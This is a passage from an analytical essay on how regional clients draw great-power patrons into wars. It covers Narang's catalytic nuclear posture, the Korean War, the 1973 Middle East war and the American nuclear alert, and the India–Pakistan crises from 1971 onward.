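Ruggiero, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, looked beyond the United States, using disputes from 1816 to 2014 to estimate what makes outsiders join a conflict. His results suggest that economic ties make outsiders less willing to fight, which keeps wars smaller but leads to more attacks because attackers expect less opposition. A measure that weakens the second link, in which a patron becomes involved, may therefore produce more regional triggers. His model also implies that China is becoming less willing to go to war over Taiwan, because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to get Russian support. That forecast depends on the model's assumptions about governments' preferences, which governments do not report.

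### Nuclear weapons as a call for help

Studies of alliances usually treat the client as a state with a treaty and a dispute. Narang adds clients that build nuclear weapons partly to secure a patron's help, a strategy he calls the catalytic posture. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), he assigns this posture to Israel from the late 1960s until about 1990, to South Africa from 1979 until it gave up its bombs around 1990, and to Pakistan from the mid-1980s until its nuclear tests in 1998. *The varieties of nuclear strategy* (Dizikes, 2014) describes the other two postures Narang identified. Under assured retaliation, which China and India practise, a state keeps enough weapons to strike back after a nuclear attack. Under asymmetric escalation, the posture of Cold War France and of Pakistan today, a state threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion.

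South Africa had the most explicit plan for drawing in a great power. It built six bombs while Cuban troops were fighting on the other side in Angola. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that if the situation in the region had seriously deteriorated, the government would have confidentially informed one or more major powers, such as the United States, about the weapons to try to persuade them to intervene. South Africa never used the plan, so nobody knows how Washington would have responded.

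Narang compared how well the three postures deterred attacks and found that only asymmetric escalation reliably discouraged conventional ones. To be deterred by a catalytic state, an enemy has to believe that the client will reveal or prepare its weapons, that the patron will notice, and that the patron will intervene in time to matter. Doubt about any of these steps gives the enemy a reason to risk an attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel had a catalytic posture.

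The posture is more dangerous for the great powers because it fails to deter the regional war. The client uses it only once that war is going badly, when the attacker's own patron may already be involved.

However, the evidence comes from only three states, and they did not adopt the posture at random. Narang argues that a state chooses it when it has a patron that might come to its aid, so the effect of the weapons is hard to separate from the effect of the patron. The posture's main purpose is also to obtain help, so deterrence is not quite the right test of it. Judging whether it obtains help requires knowing why the patron intervened, and governments seldom say that a client's nuclear threat moved them.

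### From Kim Il-sung's invasion to a war between the United States and China

The Korean War is the main counterexample to the claim that third parties rarely draw great powers into war with each other. South Korea had no defence treaty with the United States in June 1950. American troops had left in 1949, and in January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, did not mention Korea when he described the American defence perimeter in the Pacific. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026) recounts that Washington also withheld tanks and heavy artillery from South Korea, partly because it feared that its government would use them to try to take the North. By guarding against entrapment, the United States left its client easier to attack, which is the trade-off Glenn Snyder described.

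Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, triggered the war with his patrons' approval. Soviet records opened after the Cold War show that he had repeatedly asked Stalin for permission to invade. Stalin agreed in early 1950 on condition that Mao Zedong, China's leader, also consented, and Mao did so in May. Stalin made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the North if the plan failed. On 25 June the North Korean army invaded with Soviet heavy weapons.

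President Truman saw a test of American resolve by the Soviet bloc and sent forces within days. The Soviet delegate happened to be boycotting the UN Security Council because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat, so he was not there to veto American resolutions. But Ellis notes that Truman had decided to commit troops before the Council asked members for military help, so he would probably have fought without its approval. Truman also sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which Mao took as a sign that the United States was preparing to attack China.

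By October General Douglas MacArthur had driven the North Koreans back across the 38th parallel, the original border. That was all the United Nations had asked, and Truman could have stopped there. Instead he ordered MacArthur north to unify the country. Ellis thinks the quick victory made unification too tempting, and that with an election approaching, Truman also wanted a success against communism to make up for the loss of China.

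Beijing had warned many times that it would fight if American troops crossed the parallel. Morgan and his colleagues at RAND fault China for signalling too subtly, while Ellis puts more blame on the Americans who received the signals. Truman doubted that Mao had the resolve or popular support to act, and MacArthur assured him that China would stay out or suffer a massacre. Both explanations have some merit, since China sent its best-known warning through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, whom American officials considered too friendly to the communists to trust.

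Mao feared that the United States would station troops on his border and help the Nationalists return to power. In early October, Kim Il-sung, whose army had collapsed, appealed to him for soldiers. China responded by sending an army rather than a threat or a fleet, so the third and fourth links of the chain occurred at the same time. Beijing called its soldiers volunteers, which helped China and the United States avoid declaring war on each other.

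Chance played a part in the third link. In September MacArthur had landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, despite dangerous tides and the doubts of other commanders. Without that success, the campaign might have ended in a stalemate near the parallel, and China would have had less reason to enter. The rest resulted mostly from the decisions of Kim Il-sung to invade, Truman to intervene and then to go north, and Mao to fight.

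The Korean War also fits poorly into studies that look for American entrapment. South Korea was the victim of the invasion, so it did not entrap the United States in Tongfi Kim's sense. China came closer to entrapment, because North Korea started the war, lost it and needed rescue, although Mao had agreed to the invasion beforehand. A dataset of American disputes, coded for why the United States intervened, leaves out how China was drawn in. Catalytic escalation needs two patrons, and a client may draw in either of them.

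### One war in 188 disputes

If Korea is the only one of the 188 disputes in which American troops fought the army of another great power, the rate is about 0.5%. Assuming every dispute had the same independent chance of ending this way, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.9%. The count of one is also debatable, because Chinese anti-aircraft units in North Vietnam fired on American aircraft in the 1960s, although Beijing did not announce their presence.

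The same calculation for the 18 disputes with signs of entanglement gives a range of about 6% to 15%. That range is too narrow, since the disputes cluster in five episodes and Lind's objections to the coding could change the total by more than the range allows. Still, it gives a rough idea of how often allies help to draw the United States into a dispute. No similar estimate is possible for how often two patrons on opposite sides end up fighting each other, because far fewer disputes involved both patrons and almost none of those led to a war between them.

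More data of the same kind would not help much, because the missing events, wars between patrons, are rare. Crises in which two patrons threatened each other and then backed down are more common, and their records may show why the leaders did so.

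## The 1973 Middle East war and the American nuclear alert

The Middle East war of October 1973 is the best-documented crisis in which two patrons threatened each other and then backed down. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. By midnight on 24 October the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert against the Soviet Union, so all four links of the chain had occurred within nineteen days. Many of the American papers are now public, in the U.S. State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* and elsewhere. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003) collects about a hundred of them for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that gets secret records declassified. Historians know the Soviet side mainly from memoirs and interviews.

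### Sadat's limited war

In 1967 Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted the Sinai back and thought that only the United States could get Israel to return it. In 1972 he sent home thousands of Soviet military advisers, but Washington was slow to respond. That October he decided to go to war. He planned a limited attack across the Suez Canal to break the diplomatic deadlock and draw the United States, Israel's patron, into negotiations rather than into the fighting.

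The Soviet Union armed Egypt, but Soviet leaders did not learn of President Sadat's decision to go to war until October 1973. Leonid Brezhnev had already raised the danger with President Nixon on the night of 23 June, at the end of a summit in California. He kept Nixon up late to warn him that war might break out unless the superpowers pushed for talks. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that evening.

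### Two airlifts

The attack surprised Israel and the United States. According to the U.S. Defense Department's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, an aide woke Henry Kissinger in a New York hotel at 6:15 a.m. on 6 October to tell him that war was about to start. Kissinger had become secretary of state two weeks earlier and remained national security adviser. Within a day Egypt held the east bank of the canal, and Syria soon held more than half of the Golan Heights.

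The United States did not rush to resupply Israel. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, later said that this was mainly to avoid Arab criticism. William Quandt, then a White House official, thought that Kissinger also wanted an early ceasefire and was willing to let Israel suffer a little to get one. The Soviet Union began flying arms to Egypt and Syria around 10 October, and Sadat rejected a ceasefire. On 13 October the United States began its own full airlift to Israel. By 15 October the Pentagon had scheduled 17 flights a day and approved 25,000 tons of supplies.

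Kissinger told King Faisal of Saudi Arabia that the Soviet airlift had helped make the American one inevitable. Nixon told his advisers that he also wanted to preserve American credibility and expected the supplies to give him influence over Israel in later peace talks. The Arab oil producers responded with an embargo on the United States.

Syria was pressing Egypt to relieve the Syrian front. On 14 October Sadat sent his tanks deeper into the Sinai, beyond the limited war he had planned. The offensive failed, with losses that Egyptian sources put at 76 tanks and Israeli sources at 280. Its failure opened the way for Israeli forces to cross to the west bank of the canal, and Sadat soon needed Soviet help to end the war.

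### Did Israel threaten to use nuclear weapons?

Some writers give a different explanation for the American airlift. In 1976 Time magazine reported that Israel had hurriedly assembled 13 atomic bombs during the first days of the war. In *The Samson Option* (1991), the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that the Israeli war cabinet decided on 8 October to arm its nuclear missiles and aircraft, and that Israel used the threat to blackmail Washington into sending arms. If true, this would be the clearest success of what Narang calls a catalytic posture.

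Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) tested the story in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, a study for CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy. They searched open and classified American archives and interviewed surviving officials. They gave little weight to Time or Hersh, whose main sources were anonymous, and concentrated on people who had been in a position to know.

Their main American witness was Quandt. Quandt (2023) says he was acting head of the National Security Council's Middle East office and attended most of the crisis meetings. He told the CNA team that between 7 and 9 October he saw an intelligence report, based on intercepted signals, that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. The missiles were so inaccurate that he assumed they carried nuclear warheads. He did not take the report as a threat, and he never heard Kissinger mention it. Schlesinger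 remembered no such report but rated Quandt highly as a witness. The researchers could not find the report.

The Israeli evidence is thinner because officials there may not discuss the nuclear programme. Shimon Peres, who had helped create it, told the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein that there had been at most an operational check of the missiles. Yuval Ne'eman, who had been the defence minister's liaison with the Americans, wrote that preparing strategic missiles would be normal in wartime. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the ministers in the war cabinet, gave the most dramatic account. He was waiting outside the prime minister's office on 7 October, and his minister told him afterwards that Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, had asked Golda Meir, the prime minister, for permission to prepare a possible nuclear demonstration. Two ministers had objected, and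 Meir had refused.

Colby and colleagues conclude that Israel probably did ready some nuclear forces as a precaution, and that Washington probably noticed. They find no sign that these preparations influenced the airlift. The minutes of the American crisis group do not mention them, although they contain long discussions of Soviet threats later in the month. Kissinger and the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, denied any blackmail, as did William Colby, then the CIA director and the grandfather of the study's lead author.

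The denials are weak evidence, since all three men had reason to protect the secret. The lack of any mention in the minutes is stronger evidence, although Kissinger shared sensitive intelligence with very few people. The study also notes that the airlift decision came several days after the report Quandt saw. That timing is less decisive than it looks, because by Quandt's account Nixon had already agreed on 9 October to replace Israel's losses. But other pressures explain both decisions well enough, and nobody has produced a first-hand witness to a threat.

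The study leaves open the possibility that Dayan ordered the preparations himself and meant them as a signal, even though Washington did not read them that way. It also cites Ne'eman's account of a separate episode around 17 October, when Israel feared that Soviet-made Scud missiles in Egypt had nuclear warheads. The Israeli chief of staff ordered a missile battery out into the open, where Soviet satellites would see it. That signal was meant for Moscow, and the American airlift was already under way.

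Raz, in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, rejects even the more cautious version and argues that Israel did not manipulate its nuclear forces at all. Yet the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Yom Kippur War* (2022) still presents a nuclear alert on the prime minister's orders as established fact. Officials do agree that they knew Israel had nuclear weapons and might use them if it faced defeat. That gave Washington a reason to prevent an Israeli defeat even if Israel sent no signal.

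### The ceasefire and Egypt's Third Army

By 19 October Israel was winning and Sadat wanted to stop. Brezhnev asked Nixon to send Kissinger to Moscow. Before he left, Kissinger told colleagues that the trip would delay a ceasefire by a few days, which would give Israel time to advance. Nixon undermined part of this plan by granting Kissinger full authority to negotiate, which meant he could no longer stall by asking for instructions. Nixon also told him to work out a peace settlement with Brezhnev that the two superpowers would impose on their clients. Kissinger ignored this because he wanted to push the Soviet Union out of Middle East diplomacy.

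Kissinger and Brezhnev agreed on a ceasefire text on 21 October, in a single four-hour meeting. The UN Security Council adopted it as Resolution 338 early on 22 October, New York time, and called for the fighting to stop within twelve hours.

Kissinger then gave Israel reason to think it could ignore the deadline. From Moscow he cabled Dinitz that Washington would understand if Israel needed "some additional time for military dispositions". He flew to Tel Aviv on 22 October and told Meir that there would be no violent protests from Washington if her forces moved "during the night while I'm flying". The ceasefire was due to begin that evening, so he was talking about moves after the deadline. At his last meeting there, the chief of staff told him Israel had not managed to finish Egypt's Third Army and could do it in two or three days, and Kissinger did not warn him against trying.

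It is unclear who broke the ceasefire first, but that night Israel sent large forces across the canal to cut off the Third Army, which was on the east bank. On 23 October Meir told the American ambassador that her troops had orders to keep fighting until the Egyptians stopped. Brezhnev protested over the hotline, the emergency link between Moscow and Washington, and came to suspect that Kissinger had made a secret deal in Tel Aviv. The Security Council called on both armies to return to their earlier positions. Kissinger told the American ambassador to the UN to delay and confuse that issue.

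The National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003) largely blames the crisis on these conversations. "Green light" is a little strong, since Kissinger offered Israel some extra hours and Israel used them to trap an army. He later wrote that he had feared he might have emboldened the Israelis. But in November he told Meir that he would have acted differently in Moscow had he known her plans, which is hard to reconcile with what he had heard in Tel Aviv. Kissinger was a willing patron who wanted Israel to gain more ground, but Israel went further than he thought safe.

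### The night of 24 October

On the morning of 24 October, American officials thought the worst was over. The Washington Special Actions Group, the committee that managed the crisis, met at 10:21 a.m. The White House minutes, *Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* (1973), record that the group agreed to send observers to the canal and to speed up supplies by sea so that the airlift could end. Each member was also to write a critique of how they had handled the crisis.

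Meanwhile, Sadat was trying to save his army. On 23 October he had asked Nixon to intervene, by force if necessary. The next day he called publicly for both superpowers to send troops or observers. Kissinger opposed this because it would put Soviet soldiers in Egypt. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told him that Moscow would support such a force at the UN, Kissinger replied that the Soviets could have a confrontation if they wanted one.

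The table gives the main events of the next day in Washington time, seven hours behind Moscow.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October, 8:55 p.m. | The White House tells Sadat that it will veto a superpower force |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Dobrynin reads Kissinger a letter from Brezhnev by telephone |
| 10:30 p.m. | The crisis group meets |
| 11:41 p.m. | Admiral Moorer orders American forces to DEFCON 3 |
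| 11:55 p.m. | The White House sends Sadat a second message |
| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | An American reply reaches the Soviet embassy |
| Early afternoon | The Security Council creates a UN force |
| 3:40 p.m. | Brezhnev's answer arrives |

Brezhnev proposed in his letter that the two powers send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Washington refused, he wrote, Moscow would urgently have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat close to the discussions, later said Brezhnev added this sentence himself to pressure Washington. By his account, nobody in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, planned to send troops or expected a military response. Israelyan called the letter an overreaction to Sadat's pleas and to a gloomy assessment of the Egyptian position. Slow communications made the crisis worse. Moscow believed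 a major attack was under way, while the Americans believed the front was quiet.

The Americans had their own reasons for alarm. The Soviet Union had halted its airlift, and Kissinger feared that Moscow needed the aircraft to carry soldiers. Some East German units were on alert, and transport planes in Budapest seemed to be preparing to fly to Egypt.

Six men made the decision: Kissinger; his deputy, Brent Scowcroft; Schlesinger; William Colby; Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff. None of them held elected office. The vice-president had resigned two weeks earlier, and Nixon was preoccupied with Watergate. Burr writes that Nixon played no part in the discussions and did not see the letter until the next day. In a passage of his memoirs quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), Nixon says that Haig told him about the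 letter and that he asked for a meeting to plan a firm reaction. Both accounts may be true if Haig gave him only the gist, but in either case Nixon was not in the room when his advisers chose a nuclear alert.

DEFCON 3 is the highest state of readiness in peacetime. American forces in the Pacific were already at that level, but most others were not. The group also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean. The alert may also have been meant to warn Israel that its advance had become dangerous.

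The second message to Sadat, sent fourteen minutes after the alert order, has attracted far less attention. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he wanted Sadat to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops, which would leave Moscow without a pretext for sending them. Sadat soon dropped the invitation and asked for an international force instead.

### Standing down

The group replied to Brezhnev in Nixon's name, rejecting the joint force, denying that anyone was violating the ceasefire on a significant scale, and warning that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences". They offered to let a few American and Soviet non-combat personnel join the UN observers. Dobrynin angrily telephoned Kissinger to ask why Washington was creating the impression of a dangerous crisis. Kissinger played down the alert, blamed it on domestic politics and promised to cancel it the next day.

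At a meeting later that day, Schlesinger suggested that the Soviets might be genuinely worried about the Third Army and might suspect the Americans of urging Israel on. He was probably right, but the alert was already in force.

According to Israelyan's memoir, some Politburo members wanted to answer the alert with military measures, but Brezhnev preferred not to respond to it at all. Dobrynin (1973) copied Brezhnev's reply to Nixon into his journal in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*. In the reply, Brezhnev disputed that Israel had stopped firing and said that he had sent 70 observers to Egypt and expected the United States to do the same. Security Council Resolution 340 set up a UN force that excluded troops from the Council's permanent members, so neither superpower had to accept the other's troops there. The United States began to relax the alert on 26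 October, though it kept some forces around the Mediterranean at higher readiness for longer.

The Third Army was still short of food and water. On the evening of 26 October Brezhnev used the hotline again to demand that Nixon restrain Israel. Kissinger sent Dinitz a copy and told him at about 11 p.m. that Israel would not be allowed to destroy the Third Army, and that Washington would join the other members of the Security Council against Israel unless it let supplies through by 8 a.m. At 6:20 a.m. Israel accepted an Egyptian proposal for direct talks and a supply convoy. Schlesinger explained the American position a few days later, as recorded in the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973). He said Israel could keep the Third Army as a hostage, but destroying it would compromise American honour.

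Sadat got most of what he had gone to war for. By January 1974 Kissinger had brokered an Israeli withdrawal from the canal, and Egypt was moving from the Soviet camp to the American one. Sadat's appeal for troops had helped bring the superpowers into confrontation, and the United States, his new patron, then rescued his army.

### What the alert achieved

Nixon and Kissinger maintained that the alert had stopped a Soviet intervention. In *The Political Utility of Nuclear Weapons* (1982), Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart argued that the nuclear threat had been useful. They interpreted it as a warning that Soviet troops in Egypt could start a chain of events that might end in nuclear war, rather than as a threat of immediate attack. Schelling called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance." Blechman and Hart also stressed the risks of relying on such threats.

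Lebow and Stein, in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), drew on interviews with Soviet officials to argue that the alert was unnecessary and could have provoked the Soviets. If Moscow had no plan to send troops, there was nothing to deter. Two interpretations based on newly released Soviet documents differ over what Brezhnev wanted. Radchenko's *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018) attributes his conduct to bad crisis management. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) describes him as trying to exploit Watergate to win the war for the Arabs. Both could be right, since a leader who hoped to take advantage of Nixon's weakness could still misjudge his response.

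The evidence favours Lebow and Stein on Soviet intentions, though it comes largely from officials' later recollections. It does not show what Brezhnev would have done if Israel had destroyed the Third Army. Even if he was prepared to send troops, the alert is only one possible reason he held back. Within a day of Brezhnev's letter, Sadat had dropped his request for Soviet troops, the fighting had begun to subside and the Security Council had created a peacekeeping force. The American message to Sadat may have done as much as the alert to keep Soviet soldiers out of Egypt, and at much less risk.

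The Americans may also have been reacting to a Soviet ship, not just the letter. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that newly declassified CIA briefings linked the alert to a ship thought to be taking nuclear weapons to Egypt. Kissinger told the British ambassador on 31 October that such a ship had passed through the Bosporus and returned without its cargo. But on 21 November he said publicly that there was no confirmed evidence of nuclear weapons in Egypt. The records Burr collected of the night of 24 October focus on the letter and Soviet troop movements, so the ship was probably not the main cause of the alert.

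The crisis group was unsure whether the Soviet threat was real. Quandt thought the letter was a bluff, and later said, "we wanted to teach him a lesson". Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat the next day that it was a bluff. Years later he said he had not thought it was a bluff, but could not have taken the chance. Dobrynin claimed that in November Kissinger privately expressed regret for a rash move.

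Scott Sagan was more concerned with how military forces behave during an alert. In *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) he compared the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973, and argued that the leaders who ordered them did not fully understand or control what their forces would do. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how mechanics repairing an alarm at a Michigan air base set it off by mistake during the 1973 alert. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before an officer called them back. The danger would have been greater if Soviet forces had been going on alert at the same time.

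It is uncertain whether Soviet nuclear forces were alerted. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) writes that Moscow reportedly issued a preliminary order to begin alerting them. This is hard to reconcile with Israelyan's account of a decision not to respond, unless commanders acted before the Politburo met or Brezhnev stopped the process early.

Kissinger expected to keep the alert secret, but the press reported it within hours, which made it harder for Brezhnev to ignore. The NATO allies had no part in the decision, and Washington did not officially inform them until more than seven hours after the order, even though several hosted American bases. Their complaints reflected the fear of entrapment that Glenn Snyder described, although in this case the allies feared that their patron's commitments would draw them into a war.

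### The agreements of 1971 and 1973

The superpowers already had two agreements designed to prevent an unwanted nuclear war. The first, signed on 30 September 1971, dealt with accidents. Each government promised to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. It had to notify the other at once if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Each also had to give notice of test missiles that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

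This agreement offered some protection against the false-flag plots that worried Burns and Kahn, since an attacked government could ask its rival about a missile of unknown origin. During the 1970 arms talks, Soviet negotiators had sought a pact for joint action against a third country that launched a provocative nuclear attack. The Americans refused because they thought the proposal was aimed at China. The accidents agreement had no bearing on the October 1973 crisis, because neither side had suffered an unexplained incident and nothing in the text required a government to announce that it was raising its readiness.

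The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 22 June 1973, fitted the crisis much better. In Article I the two countries agreed to prevent situations that could dangerously worsen their relations and to avoid military confrontations. In Article II they renounced the threat or use of force against each other, each other's allies and other countries in circumstances that might endanger international peace. Article IV covered catalytic escalation almost exactly. It required the two governments to consult urgently and make every effort to avert nuclear war if relations between other countries appeared to risk one involving either superpower. But Article VI preserved their right of self-defence and their obligations to allies. The agreement had no enforcement mechanism, and each government judged for itself when the risk was serious enough to require consultation.

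The first test of the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War came the day after it was signed, when Brezhnev raised the Middle East with Nixon in California without result. In early October Moscow learned that Egypt and Syria, both Soviet clients, were about to attack Israel. It began to evacuate the families of its advisers but did not warn Washington. A warning might have prevented the war, but it would have betrayed both clients.

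Once the fighting began, the American and Soviet governments talked constantly, and the Moscow meeting produced a ceasefire in two days. Kissinger told his staff on 23 October that the war could easily have escalated without the close relationship with the Soviet Union. But he had also used the talks to buy time for Israel.

Consultation failed on 24 October, when it was most needed. In his letter, Brezhnev proposed joint action but also made a threat that arguably broke Article II. The Americans cited that article in their reply, which they delivered six hours after raising their own nuclear readiness. If they had asked Dobrynin what the letter meant before ordering the alert, they might have learned that Brezhnev was still waiting for an answer. They might also have received a false assurance, and the officials deciding on the alert feared that Soviet troops could be in the air by morning.

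Whether the consultations succeeded depended mostly on what each patron wanted for its client. They failed between 22 and 24 October, when Moscow wanted the Israeli advance to stop at once and Washington was in less of a hurry. On 26 October both governments wanted the Egyptian Third Army to survive, and a Soviet hotline message helped Kissinger put pressure on Israel.

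## American and Chinese involvement in India–Pakistan crises

In December 1971, two years before the October war, Nixon and Kissinger tried to widen the war between India and Pakistan. They sent an aircraft carrier towards India and encouraged China to move troops to the Indian border, although the Soviet Union might have responded by attacking China. After India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States and China usually worked to stop fighting between them. In May 2025, however, Pakistan fought India with Chinese aircraft and missiles, and for the first two days the American government said the war was none of its business.

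### The carrier and the Chinese border in 1971

In 1971 Pakistan had two parts, with India between them. In March its army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan to crush a movement for self-rule. Millions of refugees fled to India, which armed the rebels. Bishoyi, writing for an Indian defence institute, dates the start of open war to 3 December, when Pakistan's air force struck eleven Indian airfields.

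India and Pakistan both already had powerful backers in 1971. India had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in August. Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, had carried the secret messages that opened relations between Washington and Beijing, and Nixon was due to visit China the following February. According to the U.S. State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*, Kissinger and Huang Hua, the Chinese ambassador to the United Nations, agreed on 23 November to resist Indian military action against Pakistan.

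*Playing at War*, an article in the Indian magazine *Open*, describes three simultaneous moves that Kissinger proposed after the 1971 war began. Iran and Jordan would send Pakistan American-made aircraft, which American law did not allow. China would mass troops on the Indian border, and an American carrier group would sail to the Bay of Bengal.

Kissinger thought East Pakistan was already lost. Outlook India's *'The Partition Of Pakistan Is A Fact'* reprints White House tapes in which he expected India to turn on West Pakistan next and annex Pakistan's part of Kashmir, which both countries claim. India denied any such plan, and historians still dispute whether its leaders considered one. According to the U.S. State Department's *256. Editorial Note*, Kissinger also warned Nixon on 9 December that letting India dismember an American ally would have severe effects in Iran, Indonesia and the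 Middle East. He admitted that the United States would lose if Moscow pressed on to the end.

Nixon ordered ships of the Seventh Fleet to the Bay of Bengal on 10 December 1971. In a conversation that day, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-7, Documents on South Asia, 1969-1972*, he wanted the carriers kept moving and asked whether Kissinger could tell the Chinese that it would help if they moved some forces. Kissinger met Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations, in New York that evening and offered China backing against the Soviet Union. According to the American record, he said that if China took measures to protect its own security, the United States would oppose any effort by others to interfere.

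On Sunday 12 December Huang asked for an urgent meeting, and Nixon and Kissinger assumed that China had decided to intervene. In a taped discussion that morning, Kissinger argued that the United States could not stand aside if the Soviet Union attacked China in response, and Nixon asked whether he meant using nuclear weapons. Nixon accepted the argument but did not decide what he would do.

Alexander Haig, then Kissinger's deputy, went to New York in his place. The White House record of the meeting shows that the two men had guessed wrong. Huang read out a printed text accepting a ceasefire followed by troop withdrawals, on condition that nobody recognised Bangladesh, the state the rebels had proclaimed in East Pakistan. He said China was "stepping up support and assistance to Pakistan", but did not mention Chinese troops.

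Haig then spent much of the half-hour defending American resolve. He said the fleet would pass through the Strait of Malacca the next day. Jordan had sent Pakistan six fighters and intended to send up to fourteen, and Turkey might send as many as twenty-two aircraft. He asked the Chinese not to call American measures weak or vacillating. By then Washington was acting partly to impress Beijing, though Pakistan had not asked it to.

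A three-power confrontation would have required China to move troops, the Soviet Union to attack China, and the United States to fight for China. None of this happened. The most dangerous period was the few hours on 12 December when Nixon had accepted that the United States would fight for China, because he wrongly believed that Chinese troops were already moving. If China had sent even a token force to the border that day, perhaps only to embarrass India, Nixon might have treated it as the start of a superpower crisis.

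Moscow also had reason to end the war. At 3 a.m. on 14 December it sent an assurance that India had no plans to seize West Pakistani territory. That evening Kissinger offered to drop the American demand for an Indian withdrawal if Moscow dropped its demand for a political settlement. He asked the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov why the two powers should damage their relations over Bangladesh when they had larger matters to settle, such as the Middle East. The State Department's volume prints these talks alongside Kissinger's *Telegram From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1971).

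The Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December, and India announced a ceasefire in the west. Kissinger credited American pressure with saving West Pakistan, but if India had no plan to attack it, the pressure achieved nothing there. The American carrier arrived too late to affect the fighting in the east and left Indians with a lasting grievance.

### Why China held back

The Soviet Union had built up large forces on the Chinese border since the two countries fought there in 1969. Kissinger complained to Vorontsov that Soviet threats to China had served as a guarantee and cover for India. Open's *How two madmen brought the world to the brink of a third great war* cites a CIA source in Delhi who reported that Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, claimed the Soviets had promised to counter any Chinese move. Chinese leaders had to allow for such a promise whether or not Moscow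 had made it.

China had only a verbal American offer to weigh against that danger. The two governments had been in direct contact for five months and had no alliance or formal diplomatic relations, so Chinese leaders had little reason to risk their northern provinces on Kissinger's word. The Chinese high command was also in disarray, because the defence minister, Lin Biao, had died in September while fleeing after an alleged coup plot. Snow blocked many of the Himalayan passes, and the war in the east lasted only thirteen days.

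China's interest in Pakistan was limited too. An assessment from that month, reproduced in the online document collection *November 1971*, held that Beijing wanted to avoid a war and had no vital interest in Pakistan's unity. It concluded that China mainly wanted to prevent a Pakistani humiliation that would embarrass China and make the Soviet Union the arbiter of the region. The collection does not identify the assessment's author, but the assessment is consistent with what Huang told Haig. In Korea, by contrast, an American army was approaching China's own border.

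These reasons all favored Chinese restraint, so it is hard to know which mattered most. Together they suggest that a patron's encouragement matters less than the threat from the other side, since China refused to act even though both Pakistan and the United States wanted it to.

### Five crises compared

The table covers five later crises. Three began with attacks on India that India blamed on militants based in Pakistan. The 1990 crisis grew out of an uprising in Indian Kashmir. In 1999, Pakistani soldiers disguised as militants occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

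| Crisis | United States | China | Together or opposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Feared a nuclear war; sent Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, to both capitals | Wanted calm; urged the two sides to talk | Same aim, separate efforts |
| 1999 | Wanted Pakistan to withdraw; President Clinton refused its prime minister's plea for help | Wanted no part in the operation; advised a return to earlier positions | Together |
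| 2001–02 | Needed Pakistani troops on the Afghan border; sent senior officials and obtained Pakistani promises to curb militants | Wanted to reassure Pakistan without a war; advised restraint | Together, with Washington leading |
| 2008 | Wanted Indian restraint and Pakistani arrests; sent its secretary of state and top military officer | Wanted calm; sent a deputy foreign minister and declined to shield militants from UN sanctions | Together, more closely than before |
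| 2019 | Accepted an Indian air strike, then pressed both sides to stop | Wanted calm; urged restraint but blocked UN sanctions on a militant leader until May | Together on ending the fighting, opposed on sanctions |

The American role in the 1990 crisis is the most contested. Narang classifies Pakistan's nuclear posture at the time as catalytic, and some accounts claim that Pakistan readied a nuclear weapon to draw Washington into the crisis. Some American officials denied seeing any such preparation. Either way, Washington sent an envoy to calm both countries and did not intervene on Pakistan's behalf.

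Pakistan learned a harder lesson about its patrons at Kargil. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) writes that Indian intelligence intercepted a telephone call in which General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, was speaking from Beijing. The call showed that the army had planned the operation. India sent the transcripts to foreign capitals, which made it hard for anyone to support Pakistan's claim that the intruders were Kashmiri fighters. When Nawaz Sharif, the Pakistani prime minister, flew to Washington in July, Clinton told him to withdraw.

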